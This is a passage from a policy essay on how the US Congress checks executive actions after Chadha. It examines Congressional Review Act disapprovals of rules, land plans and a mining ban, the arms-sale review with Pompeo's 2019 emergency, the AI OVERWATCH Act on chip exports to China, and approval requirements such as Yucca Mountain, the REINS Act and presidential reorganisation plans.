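All but two of these resolutions date from years when a new president from the other party took office and his party controlled both chambers. The two exceptions, in 2018 and 2026, also overturned actions taken before the president's term. Only one resolution overturned a rule issued under the president who signed it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued that rule in 2017, when an Obama appointee still ran it, so it fits the case of a body outside the president's control. But a change of party does not guarantee disapprovals. Democrats overturned nothing when they took over the White House in 2009 with majorities in both chambers.

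Presidents vetoed another 17 disapprovals (Obama five, Trump one and Biden eleven). Congress did not override any of them, and no president has signed a disapproval of a rule that his own appointees made. Only two of the four situations have therefore occurred under the act.

Under a two-house veto, all 17 vetoed resolutions would have taken effect, since both chambers had passed them. This count probably overstates how much power Congress lost through *Chadha* in these cases. Some members may have voted for a resolution only because they knew the president would veto it.

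The total is also small compared with the number of rules. Members introduced more than 500 disapprovals between 1996 and March 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*, while agencies issued over 109,000 rules. Most rules are routine and nobody wants to overturn them, so the 17 vetoes are better evidence than the low overall rate that disapproval resolutions are weak.

The American Action Forum, a centre-right research group that tracks these resolutions, likewise concludes that they usually succeed only when the White House changes party and the new president's party controls Congress. Those conditions will not return before 2029. From January 2027 Democrats will be able to pass disapprovals of the Trump administration's rules, but Trump can veto them.

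### Land plans and mining bans

The act covers rules, not orders that settle a particular case, so it would seem to exclude most individual executive decisions. But nine of the 22 disapprovals in 2025 concerned actions that the agencies had not regarded as rules when they took them. Three of those actions were waivers for California's vehicle emission standards, and the Senate disapproved the waivers against its parliamentarian's advice. The other six were plans for particular areas of federal land.

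A land plan sets out what people may do in an area, including where companies can lease land for coal or oil. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land, had not submitted these six plans to Congress. In the summer of 2025 Republicans began asking the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, whether the plans were rules. The office found that they were, and the Senate's 60 days ran from that finding instead of from the plans' own dates.

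Congress could therefore reach well beyond Biden's last five months. The oldest of the six plans, for the National Petroleum Reserve in Alaska, dated from April 2022. Trump signed the resolution disapproving it on 5 December 2025, the first disapproval of a land plan under the act, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025). He signed the other five on 11 December. One of those plans had closed federal coal around Buffalo, Wyoming, to future leasing, and another covered 13.3 million acres of central Alaska. The Regulatory Review objects that this method has no obvious stopping point before 1996, when the act took effect. The objection seems right, at least for plans that agencies never submitted.

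In 2026 Congress applied the act to an even more specific decision. In January 2023 the Interior Department had closed 225,504 acres of national forest in Minnesota to mineral and geothermal leasing for twenty years to protect the Boundary Waters wilderness. The House voted to overturn the order in January 2026, the Senate followed in April by 50 votes to 49, and Trump signed the resolution on 27 April. E&E News' *Congress overturns Biden’s Boundary Waters mining ban* reports that Congress had never before used the act against an order withdrawing land from mining or drilling. According to the American Action Forum, the Government Accountability Office had not determined that the order was a rule.

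The two-house veto from the Arizona case also covered this withdrawal. Even if the veto had still been enforceable, Congress probably would not have used it to protect mining in Minnesota, because Democrats controlled the Senate in 2023. Three years later, Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency, and a joint resolution worked as well as the two-house veto would have.

The bar on similar rules may be especially strong for a decision about one place, because an agency can often redesign a regulation but has few different ways to ban mining in the same forest. The resolution's sponsor, Pete Stauber, claimed in *President Trump Signs Stauber Bill into Law, Ending Biden's Illegal Mining Ban* (Office of Congressman Pete Stauber, 2026) that no Democratic president would ever again be able to ban mining in the area unilaterally. He may be right, but a court could decide that a shorter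 ban, or one over a smaller area, is not substantially the same.

Deadlines still limit what Congress can do. Utah's members tried to overturn the plan for the Grand Staircase-Escalante monument, which covers nearly two million acres, but missed the 60-day deadline in June 2026, according to Llanes's *Utah lawmakers have run out of time* (2026). In September Senator Mike Lee took a first step against the plan for another Utah monument, Bears Ears, according to *Bears Ears National Monument Management Plan Under Republican Attack* (2026), a post by the Western Watersheds Project, a conservation group that opposes him. On 3 December the Senate voted 51 to 46 to overturn the federal government's authorisation of California's pollution rules for ships in port. Governor Gavin Newsom said a federal court had already found that the administration acted unlawfully in submitting the authorisation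 to Congress, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Blasts Senate Republicans Over Vote to Overturn California Port Air Rules* (2026).

Republicans may come to regret treating land plans as rules, because agencies must submit rules to Congress before they take effect. Plaintiffs in an Oregon lawsuit argue that plans never submitted are therefore invalid, which could affect millions of acres (Brown, 2026, *Oregon lawsuit could upend federal management of public lands*). Existing oil and gas leases could also be at risk because they depend on such plans, according to The Regulatory Review.

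The Minnesota resolution could still reverse the department's decision three years later because the decision was a ban, and once it was lifted, companies could apply to mine again. If the department had approved a mine in 2023 and the company had dug it, a resolution in 2026 could not have restored the land. Similarly, a new president and Congress could lift a previous administration's freeze on AGI training runs, but they could not recall a model that the previous administration had released for anyone to copy.

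### What failed disapprovals achieve

Defenders of joint resolutions of disapproval can argue that they may be useful even if a veto is certain. The prospect of a vote may deter officials from making an unpopular decision, the review may give Congress information, and the vote puts members on record.

The best evidence of deterrence comes from the last year of the Biden administration. The Regulatory Review describes how the White House's regulatory office hurried its most important rules, including limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles and power plants, so that agencies finished them before the carryover period began. Before letting later rules proceed, the office considered how likely Congress was to disapprove them. During the carryover period, agencies issued more than 100 major rules without court-approved deadlines, and Congress overturned only two that the office had reviewed. By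 contrast, five of the 13 conventional disapprovals in 2025 overturned rules that agencies issued late in the term under court-ordered deadlines.

Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the article, ran that office, so he had an interest in presenting its strategy as a success. The new Congress may also have left some rules alone because it liked them or had other priorities. Still, the account is plausible, and it shows officials planning around a possible disapproval. They were worried that the next president would sign a resolution, since Biden could veto any that passed during his term. An official whose president will be in office for another three years has much less reason to worry about disapproval. Biden's officials also mostly changed when they issued rules, and there is less evidence that they changed what the rules said.

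The evidence that Congress learns something useful is weaker. The Congressional Research Service notes that waiting periods give members time to ask for clarification and informally influence a decision, but it does not measure how often they succeed. Much of this benefit comes from the notice and the wait, which Congress could require without a special disapproval procedure.

Disapproval resolutions do force votes. Biden's eleven vetoes came in 2023 and 2024, when his party controlled the Senate, so the resolutions usually needed some Democratic support to reach him. Members also keep proposing disapprovals that have little chance of becoming law. The White House's *Statements of Administration Policy* includes a June 2026 statement on a Senate resolution against the administration's own rule on immigration appeals.

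A recorded vote can embarrass a president or help defeat a member at the next election, but neither outcome stops the executive's action in the meantime. A failed vote can even help the executive in court, and the later Senate votes on Iran might do so.

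## Arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and the same procedure for AI chips

Members of Congress introduced 274 resolutions against arms sales between 1974 and May 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Resolutions of Disapproval Under the Arms Export Control Act* (2022). None blocked a sale. Concurrent resolutions made up 172 of them, because Congress had given itself a two-house veto over major sales in 1974. In February 1986, Congress replaced the veto with a joint resolution of disapproval in response to *Chadha*.

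### How Congress reviews an arms sale

Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act covers arms sales by the US government to foreign governments and by American companies under an export licence. For most countries, the president must notify Congress of any sale above $14 million for major equipment or $50 million for other arms and services.

The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024) explains that the review begins before the formal notice. In a February 1976 letter, the Defense Department promised to give Congress early, confidential notice of large sales. The State Department now sends each proposal to the Senate Foreign Relations and House Foreign Affairs Committees 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. A member with serious concerns can place a "hold" on the sale, and the department generally does not go ahead until it has dealt with them. Like NASA's promise to the Appropriations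 Committees, this practice has no legal force.

The formal notice starts a waiting period of 30 calendar days. For NATO and its members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand, the period is 15 days, and the sale values that trigger notice are higher. Unlike the period for nuclear agreements, this one keeps running while Congress is in recess.

A joint resolution enacted within the period stops the sale. If the Senate committee has not reported a resolution within ten days, any senator who supports it can ask the full Senate to take it up. The House has no equivalent rule, so its committee can keep a resolution it dislikes from reaching the floor.

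Congress can also pass a law blocking a sale at any time before delivery. The senior members of either committee can jointly request another notice 30 days before certain shipments, which gives Congress a last chance to pass such a law. But by then the United States may have signed a contract, and breaking it could cost money and offend the buyer.

The president can skip the waiting period by stating in the notice that "an emergency exists" which requires the sale immediately in the interests of national security. He must explain the emergency in detail, but no one else has to agree that it exists.

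### The 2019 emergency

In June 2018 Bob Menendez, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, placed a hold on a sale of precision-guided munitions to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) because he was concerned about civilian deaths in Yemen, where the two countries were fighting the Houthi movement. The murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi by Saudi agents that October strengthened opposition in Congress. The administration respected the hold for almost a year.

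On 24 May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency, citing threats from Iran, and pushed through 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan worth about $8.1 billion. He could bypass the congressional hold because it was only a custom, and the waiting period because the administration could decide for itself that there was an emergency.

Some of the package did not fit that description well. It included an agreement to make parts for Paveway guided bombs in Saudi Arabia, and new production lines seem unlikely to help against a threat too urgent for a 30-day delay.

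On 20 June the Senate passed resolutions disapproving all 22 transfers, two by 53 votes to 45 and the other 20 together by 51 to 45. On 17 July the House passed three of them, all concerning guided weapons, by about 238 votes to 190. President Trump vetoed the three on 24 July. Five days later the Senate voted 45 to 40, 45 to 39 and 46 to 41 in favor of overriding the vetoes. With so many senators absent, the required two-thirds majority was between 56 and 58 votes, so each attempt fell 11 or 12 short.

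Congress lost because Trump vetoed its resolutions, but it might also have lost under the old two-house veto. The emergency exception dates from the same period as that veto, and President Carter used it in 1979 to send arms to North Yemen. A concurrent resolution had force only through section 36, so an emergency declaration could defeat it. But if both houses had overridden Trump's vetoes, the resolutions would have become laws, and the emergency declaration would not have protected the sales from them.

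The last safeguard was an investigation by the State Department's inspector general, Steve Linick, whom Trump dismissed in May 2020 before he had finished. In August, his office reported that Pompeo had followed the procedure in the act. It did not assess whether there had been an emergency, a term the act does not define. It also found that the department had not fully assessed the risk of civilian casualties from the guided weapons.

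The report also found that since January 2017 the department had approved 4,221 transfers involving Saudi Arabia and the UAE that were too small to require notice to Congress. They averaged under $3 million each, but their estimated total of $11.2 billion was more than the whole emergency package. Some included components for guided weapons. If Congress reviews only transfers above a fixed value, it can miss a large programme that officials approve in small pieces, even without an emergency.

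### How Congress won concessions in 1986

On 8 April 1986, less than two months after Congress gave up its two-house veto, President Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoon missiles, and 200 launchers and 600 reloads for the Stinger, a portable anti-aircraft missile. The Senate voted against the sale by 73 to 22 and the House by 356 to 62, which would have been enough to block it under the old rule.

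Reagan vetoed the resolution on 21 May, but told the Senate majority leader the same day that he would drop the Stingers from the sale. On 5 June, the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of the required two-thirds, and the Sidewinders and Harpoons went to Saudi Arabia.

Dropping the Stingers probably saved the rest of the sale, since at least seven senators who had voted against the original package did not vote to override. Trump made no similar concession in 2019, when both chambers were much further from the two-thirds needed to override. A joint resolution of disapproval can therefore give Congress bargaining power, but mainly when an override looks possible.

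Under the two-house veto, a president had to bargain when opponents approached a simple majority. In October 1981 the House voted 301 to 111 for a resolution to block the sale of radar aircraft and other equipment to Saudi Arabia. Reagan made a series of written commitments to Congress, and the Senate then rejected the resolution by 52 votes to 48. It was the only one of the 172 concurrent resolutions to receive a floor vote in both chambers. In 1985 Congress passed a law requiring Reagan to certify, before delivery, that the commitments had been met.

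The only joint resolution on an arms sale to become law also dates from 1985, and it led Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan until at least early 1986. Members have sometimes influenced a sale without winning any vote. In 2016, opponents of selling F-16 fighters to Pakistan failed to force a resolution against the sale out of committee, but the State Department, citing objections in Congress, told Pakistan to pay for the aircraft with its own money. The offer expired when Pakistan did not accept it in time.

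The Congressional Research Service concludes that opposition in Congress has changed the timing and content of some arms sales and may have stopped presidents from proposing others. The changes are well documented. It is plausible that opposition also prevented some proposals, but sales that a president never proposed leave little evidence.

### Later waivers and votes

Administrations of both parties have used the emergency exception since 2019. President Biden's Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, invoked it for Ukraine in 2022 and 2024. He also invoked it twice in December 2023 to send tank and artillery ammunition to Israel. In March 2025 his successor, Marco Rubio, used emergency authority to speed up about $4 billion in military assistance to Israel.

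An invasion or a continuing war is a more natural reason for urgency than the one Pompeo gave, and Congress broadly supported arming Ukraine. But the exception works the same way whether or not the reason is good.

More senators have begun to vote against arms sales to Israel, but still far too few to stop one. In April 2025, 15 supported Bernie Sanders's resolutions against bomb sales. That July, 27 supported his resolution against a rifle sale and 70 opposed it. None of these resolutions reached the president, though an administration may take such votes as a warning about future sales.

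### The AI OVERWATCH Act

In December 2025, after Trump allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 AI chips to China, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed applying the arms sale procedure to chips. In the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025), he said Congress should oversee sales of advanced chips to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales".

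As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) covers exports to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. It also covers exports to companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, so a Chinese firm could not avoid the rule by buying through a foreign subsidiary. The bill applies to data-centre chips above set levels of processing power or memory speed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025), in practice this means Nvidia's H20, which is weaker than the H200, and anything better.

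Each export would need its own licence. At least 30 days before approving one, the Commerce Department would send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking Committees the application, including the number of chips, the buyer and any conditions. It would also have to certify that:

- enforceable safeguards ensure that the buyer has not helped, and will not help, the country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities;
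- the sale will not reduce the supply of chips to American customers;
- the sale will not harm America's lead over that country in total computing power.

If Congress enacted a joint resolution against the export within the 30 days, the department could not issue the licence.

Under the bill's text, the two committees receive the documents, but only a joint resolution can stop the licence. Like other disapproval statutes, the bill would add only notice, time and a faster vote, here under the Senate's procedure for arms sales. Some press accounts said the committees themselves could block a sale, but that would be a committee veto, which *Chadha* forbids.

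The bill is stricter than section 36 because it has no emergency exception, so an official could not avoid the wait as Pompeo did. It also sets no minimum value, so a company could not escape review by splitting a large order into small ones.

But 30 days is very little time if the president opposes the resolution. Suppose a senator introduces one on the day the committees receive the papers. The Senate committee can keep it for ten days. The president then has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it, so Congress would have to send it to him by about day 18 to be sure of a decision by day 30. That would leave the two chambers roughly eight days to pass it and practically no time to override a veto.

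The same problem exists for arms but matters less. In 1986, Congress passed its resolution one day before the 30 days ended and tried to override the veto four weeks later, before the missiles had shipped. A fighter aircraft may take years to deliver, but a chipmaker with stock in a warehouse could ship soon after receiving its licence, and a law passed the following month would stop only the remaining chips.

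The certifications may therefore limit sales more than the vote would. An honest official would struggle to certify that a Chinese company will never help the Chinese state, particularly since the bill requires an explanation of how the licence deals with laws that compel companies to assist security agencies. A less scrupulous official could sign anyway, and Congress would again need two-thirds of each chamber to block the sale.

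### The objections and the committee vote

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Trump supporters on social media opposed the bill, according to Al Jazeera's *US House panel advances bill to give Congress authority* (2026). They mainly complained that it undermined Trump's authority. This is a weak legal objection, because Commerce officials license exports under a statute that Congress can change, and the president could veto any resolution against a sale. However, the bill would delay every covered sale and could turn each one into a public dispute.

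Other opponents argued that the chips Trump had approved were not the most advanced and that selling them would keep China dependent on American technology. The bill's supporters doubted this. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), from a group that campaigned for the legislation, cites an estimate by the former official Chris McGuire that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Both arguments depend partly on whether China would slow its own chip programme if it could buy American chips. Mast's bill would require the administration to answer that question in a national strategy before it approved any sales.

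On 21 January 2026 the committee approved an amended bill by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The amendments added a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China and let the White House add countries to the list. Senior Democrats supported the bill after the ban was added, according to the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026).

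### The Senate version and the defence bill

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a Senate version in April with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four others. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) kept the licences, the certifications and the 30-day wait, but extended the wait to 60 days for applications that reach Congress between 10 July and 7 September, so that it would not expire during the summer recess. It left out the House bill's joint resolution of disapproval. Members could still propose a law against a licence, but without that fast procedure a minority of senators could hold it up.

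The Senate version also banned exports of the most powerful chips. In July Banks got the act into the Senate's annual defence bill, with the ban set at 18 months, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). He presented it as putting Trump's existing policy on top-end chips into law, which probably made it easier for Republicans to support.

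Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, Mills reported in September (*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). Nvidia had succeeded the year before, when Congress dropped an earlier chip measure by Banks from the defence bill, but this time the campaign appears to have failed. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congressional leaders had needed only his approval to include them (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). At the Senate hearing that day, Banks accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of changing sides after spending $5 million to fight Banks's legislation.

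As of 4 December, Congress had neither released nor passed the final defence bill. Faisal reports that it would give Congress 30 days to block licences for advanced chips that the ban does not cover. The bill might let Congress do this through Mast's joint resolution, or it might only set a waiting period in which Congress could try to pass an ordinary law.

The defence bill gives the chip measures a better chance of becoming law than a separate resolution would. Congress has passed such a bill every year for more than half a century, and vetoing it puts much more at risk than one export. Trump vetoed the defence bill for 2021, and Congress overrode him, which it had failed to do over the Saudi and Emirati arms sales. Under the ban, Trump would also need Congress to pass a new law before he could sell Blackwell chips to China during the 18 months, instead of Congress needing to pass one to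 stop him.

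## Joint resolutions of approval and the end of presidential reorganization plans

Requiring a joint resolution of approval reverses the default. A proposed executive action is unlawful until both chambers have passed the resolution and the president has signed it, so Congress can block the action by doing nothing. The president's veto no longer protects the action, because vetoing the resolution would block his own proposal.

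In the harbour example, votes of 300 to 120 in the House and 60 to 40 in the Senate could not cancel the lease over the president's veto. If the statute had required approval, the same 300 representatives would have stopped the lease without the Senate's help. If every member votes and the vice president breaks ties for the president, stopping an action takes 218 representatives or 51 senators, the same as under a one-house veto. But an approval requirement is stricter, because the action also fails if either chamber never votes.

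The Congressional Research Service expects approval requirements to reflect Congress's wishes more closely than disapproval procedures do, but it also sees drawbacks. The executive may be unable to act in time on urgent matters. A proposal that most members support can fail because Congress is busy with something else. If the executive makes such proposals often, voting on them takes up a lot of Congress's time.

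### Yucca Mountain

Congress included an approval requirement in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which governs the choice of a burial site for the country's spent nuclear fuel. The Secretary of Energy recommends a site to the president, who recommends it to Congress. The choice then takes effect without a congressional vote unless the host state objects within sixty days. An objection blocks the site unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of approval within ninety days of continuous session.

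President George W. Bush recommended Yucca Mountain in Nevada on 15 February 2002, and Governor Kenny Guinn objected on 8 April. The House approved the site on 8 May by 306 votes to 117. On 9 July the Senate voted 60 to 39 to take up the resolution and then passed it by voice vote. Bush signed it two weeks later.

Nevada needed only to win in one chamber or delay a vote past the deadline. Under a disapproval procedure, it would have had to persuade two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto by Bush. The state still lost, because most members came from states that wanted to send their nuclear waste elsewhere.

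Nevada then sued, and in *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA* (2004) a federal appeals court upheld the resolution. The court also held that the state's complaints about how the Secretary and the president had reached their recommendations were moot, because Congress had settled the choice of site by law. Approval therefore gave the decision legal protection that it would not have had if Congress had merely failed to disapprove it. But the Obama administration abandoned the project, Congress stopped funding it, and the site has never received any waste.

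### The REINS Act

Most of the argument about whether approval requirements are constitutional concerns the Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny (REINS) Act, a bill that Congress has never enacted. It would require congressional approval for every "major rule", roughly any regulation with an annual economic effect above $100 million. Under a version published by the House Rules Committee, a rule would fail if a joint resolution of approval had not become law within 70 working days of Congress. The president could put a rule into effect without approval for one 90-day period if he made a specified determination. This exception is tighter than the one for arms sales because the rule would lapse unless Congress approved it. The House has passed the bill several times, and members introduced it again in 2025.

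The idea dates from the aftermath of *Chadha*. Papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *JGR/Legislative Veto* file show that by May 1984 members of Congress had proposed requiring approval of all major rules, and that the administration had not settled on a position. John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and now Chief Justice, wrote in a 1983 memo that such a law would "hobble agency rulemaking". Representative Steve Cohen, an opponent of the bill, quoted the memo thirty years later at a hearing published as the House Judiciary Committee's *REINS Act of 2013* (2013).

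The law professor Jonathan Adler gives the main constitutional defence of the bill in *Would the REINS Act Rein In Federal Regulation?*. He argues that agencies can make rules only because Congress delegates that power to them, and that Congress can take it back. The bill would withdraw their power to issue major rules and let them send Congress proposals instead. Congress would then legislate in the ordinary way, with both chambers voting and the president signing. Adler cites a 1984 lecture by Stephen Breyer, then a judge and later a Supreme Court justice, who thought that an approval requirement could serve the same purpose as the legislative veto without its constitutional defect. Laurence Tribe of Harvard agreed that the requirement would be constitutional but thought it a bad idea.

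Ronald Levin, in *The REINS Act*, calls the proposal theory a fiction. Under the bill, an agency would still issue a rule under its existing statute, and one chamber could block the rule by declining to approve it. Levin thinks this bears a "fatal resemblance" to a one-house veto. At the 2013 hearing he added that the scheme Breyer had discussed was different because it would not have left approved measures open to the usual challenges in court.

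James Gattuso of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, replied at the same hearing that Levin's argument would apply to ordinary bills too. Any bill fails if one chamber refuses to pass it, and nobody calls that a legislative veto. This reply is good if the agency is asking for a power it does not have, but weaker if the agency already has the power to make the rule and one chamber is stopping it.

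The Center for Progressive Reform's *Why the REINS Act Is Unconstitutional* opposes the bill on different grounds. It accepts that the bill creates no one-house veto, since a rule would take effect only through bicameralism and presentment. It objects that Congress would pass something in the form of a law while denying it the effect of one. Under the bill, approval does not add to the agency's authority or cure any legal defect in the rule. Even after both chambers and the president had approved a rule, a court could strike it down and the agency could amend it.

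Another law professor, Jonathan Siegel, had defended an earlier version of the bill against this objection. He pointed to cases in which Congress approved something an agency had already done, and to drug laws that let the Attorney General add or remove substances on lists that Congress wrote. The Center for Progressive Reform replies that in those cases Congress either settled the question of the agency's authority or expressly delegated the power to make changes, neither of which the REINS Act would do.

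Siegel's conclusion seems right even if his examples do not fit perfectly. A law can remove one obstacle and leave others in place. If Congress had banned all harbour leases and then lifted the ban for one harbour, it would have legislated, even though a lease there would still have to comply with environmental law. An approval does not have to do more than this. The Yucca Mountain resolution did more because of the statute behind it.

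### Two drafts of the same clause

The dispute between Adler and Levin depends on whether the executive holds a power that Congress is blocking or has no power until Congress grants it. The Congressional Research Service likewise suspects that the answer may turn on whether Congress is voting on a legal rule or a mere proposal. Congress could write the harbour statute either way:

- **Suspended lease:** "The President may lease any surplus naval harbour. No lease shall take effect until Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it."
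- **Proposed lease:** "No officer may lease a naval harbour unless a later law authorises that lease. The President may submit proposed leases to Congress."

The same votes would produce the same leases under both drafts. But the suspended-lease draft gives the president a general power to lease harbours and then suspends each lease until it is approved. Levin could argue that when the House refuses its approval, it vetoes a decision the president was entitled to make. That argument would be harder to make about the proposed-lease draft, which only lets the president request approval for a lease.

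The suspended-lease draft would probably survive too. Under Chief Justice Burger's test, the House's vote against Chadha was legislation because it changed his legal position. A House vote refusing to approve a suspended lease would not change the shipping line's legal position, because the line has no right to use the harbour before or after the vote. Justice White made a similar argument for the legislative veto and lost, but he had to treat Congress's silence as consent, which an approval requirement does not do.

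The proposed-lease draft is still better for Congress because a court might disagree. Courts usually strike down an invalid check on a power but leave the power in place. If a court struck the second sentence from the suspended-lease draft, the president could lease every surplus harbour without anyone's approval. The proposed-lease draft avoids this risk because it grants no general power to lease harbours.

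Congress must also repeal any older law that would let the president do the same thing without approval. If a 1950 statute already allowed the Navy to lease property it did not need, the president might use that statute and never submit a proposal. The Congressional Research Service reports a related concern that an approval requirement looks more like a one-house veto when Congress adds it to an existing power without withdrawing that power.

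Adler's defence is more limited for individual decisions than for regulations, because he treats rulemaking as a legislative kind of power that agencies borrow from Congress and contrasts it with core executive functions such as investigating and prosecuting. The defence still covers leases of federal property, since the Constitution gives Congress control over that property, but it would not justify requiring congressional approval for each criminal prosecution.

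### How much work approval makes

Workload is probably a bigger problem for the REINS Act than *Chadha* is. According to a statement by Representative John Conyers in the 2013 hearing record, agencies issued 94 major rules in 2010, when the House had 116 legislative days. The bill also allowed the House to consider major rules only on certain days, and only ten days in 2012 would have qualified. At an average of about 80 major rules a year, the House would have had to consider eight on each of those days.

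Gattuso replied that close to half of major rules only transfer money under the budget, and that most of the rest are uncontroversial. Adler points out that the Senate handles several hundred nominations in a new president's first year. These answers make the task look feasible, but they also weaken the case for it. If most rules are uncontroversial, Congress would hold many votes on measures that nobody wants to stop.

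Adler (2013), in *Placing 'REINS' on Regulations*, values the REINS bill mainly as a way to make Congress accountable, and doubts that it would cut regulation as sharply as supporters and opponents expect. A member of Congress who criticises an expensive pollution rule may not want to vote against it on the record. Congress would also have to approve major rules that loosen regulation, so the bill could delay a president who wants to deregulate.

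Yucca Mountain was a much easier case for an approval requirement. The decision was rare and important, and Congress had months to consider it.

### Reorganisation plans from 1932 to 1984

Congress once replaced a legislative veto with an approval requirement across a whole field of executive decisions, the reorganisation of federal agencies. The legislative veto had begun in that field, with Hoover's bargain. The plan counts below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2012).

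| Period | Congress's check | Plans submitted | Took effect | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932–33 | One-house veto | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 1933–35 | Waiting period only | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| 1939–41 | Two-house veto | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1945–48 | Two-house veto | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 1949–73 | One-house veto | 93 | 74 | 19 |
| 1977–81 | One-house veto | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| November–December 1984 | Joint resolution of approval | 0 | 0 | 0 |

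Hoover's eleven orders account for a third of all the rejections. Excluding them, Congress rejected 22 of 115 plans, one fewer rejection than White counted in *Chadha*. Hoover blamed the veto for his failure. In January 1933 he urged Congress to give his successor reorganization power that was not subject to the veto, and Congress did.

Presidents used the authority to create some large agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 and the Federal Emergency Management Agency in 1978. They also used it for very small changes. One of President Johnson's plans moved responsibility for designing buildings and bridges at the National Zoo from the city's commissioners to the Smithsonian Institution. Such a plan could take effect without Congress spending time on it, but an approval requirement would have forced both chambers to vote on it.

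The share of plans that Congress rejected fell from three in twelve to about one in five after it replaced the two-house veto with a one-house veto in 1949. Congress rejected none of President Carter's ten plans, perhaps because the 1977 act let him amend a plan within thirty days of submitting it. He amended six, which suggests that the veto gave Congress some influence even when it rejected nothing.

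The reorganization authority Congress had given Carter expired in April 1981, and Congress did not renew it until 1984, after *Chadha*. The new law replaced the one-house veto with a joint resolution of approval, to be considered under expedited procedures. It also ratified all the earlier plans, in case the ruling had put them in doubt.

The new authority was nearly useless. Reagan signed the act on 8 November 1984, and it allowed him to submit plans only until 31 December, 53 days later. He also had to submit them while Congress was in session, but the Senate had adjourned on 12 October, the day after it passed the bill, and did not return until 3 January. No president has had the authority since.

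### Why Congress never renewed it

The authority may have lapsed because its value had been that a president's plan took effect by default, and the approval requirement ended that. Fisher calls the result "a negative one-house veto" and writes that the new procedure was so onerous that the Reagan administration decided not to ask for a renewal.

His last point conflicts with the record. In his early 1985 budget, Reagan proposed extending the authority to the end of 1988, and he repeated the request in his next two budgets. A Senate committee held a hearing, but Congress did nothing more.

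The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) describes how later presidents also sought the authority, even with an approval requirement. George W. Bush asked in 2002 for permanent authority, with a fast vote by Congress on each plan. In 2004 the House agreed to a version for the intelligence agencies, but House and Senate negotiators removed it. Barack Obama asked for the authority in 2012, hoping to merge six trade and business agencies into one. He complained that committees fought to protect their turf and lobbyists to keep things as they were.

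The senior Republican on the Senate committee that considered Obama's request was sceptical. She pointed out that Congress itself had created the Department of Homeland Security and reformed the intelligence agencies, "not by presidential fiat". An administration witness answered that Congress had created the department in response to a crisis, and that this did not show it could reorganise agencies in normal times.

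In 2018 a Senate committee approved another renewal after adding a condition that a plan would need the votes of three-fifths of the Senate unless at least five members of each party sponsored it. The full Senate never voted on the bill.

The dates better fit the other explanation, that Congress no longer wanted the bargain. Congress let the authority lapse in 1973, as the Watergate scandal grew, and did not act on requests from Presidents Nixon and Ford to renew it. Senator Robert Byrd proposed in 1973 that each plan should need the approval of both chambers, a decade before *Chadha* made a change of this kind necessary. In 1981 the Senate passed a renewal that Reagan supported, but the House ignored it. The authority had therefore lapsed two years before the Court ruled.

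Congress had also been narrowing what a reorganisation plan could do. From 1977, a president could not use one to abolish a programme created by statute or an independent regulatory agency. The 1984 act also stopped him from using a plan to rename a department or create an agency outside the existing departments and independent agencies. Even with plan authority, a president needed ordinary legislation for much of any major reorganisation.

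Members refused to renew the authority even with an approval requirement, which gave them more control than the veto they had lost, so the loss of the veto probably doesn't explain their refusal. They may have disliked the fast procedures, which would have stopped committees from blocking a plan by ignoring it. The approval requirement may still have made presidents less eager for the authority. Reagan stopped asking for it after three budgets, and George H. W. Bush, Clinton and Biden apparently never requested it directly. A president might have pressed harder for a power that let his plans take effect unless Congress objected.

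No president submitted a reorganization plan under the 1984 act, so Congress never had the chance to reject or ignore one. The history is therefore poor evidence that approval requirements make executive proposals fail. It better supports the view that fast procedures alone do not persuade Congress to renew a delegation.

### Reorganising without Congress in 2025

The latest attempt at renewal is the Reorganizing Government Act, which members introduced in both chambers in February 2025. It would restore the authority until the end of 2026 and keep the requirement for a joint resolution of approval. But it would let a plan do far more than before, including abolishing whole departments, independent regulatory agencies and programmes created by statute. The bill would forbid any plan that increased total federal staff or spending, but it does not specify who would check the figures. A House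 committee approved it on 25 March 2025, and it had gone no further by mid-December.

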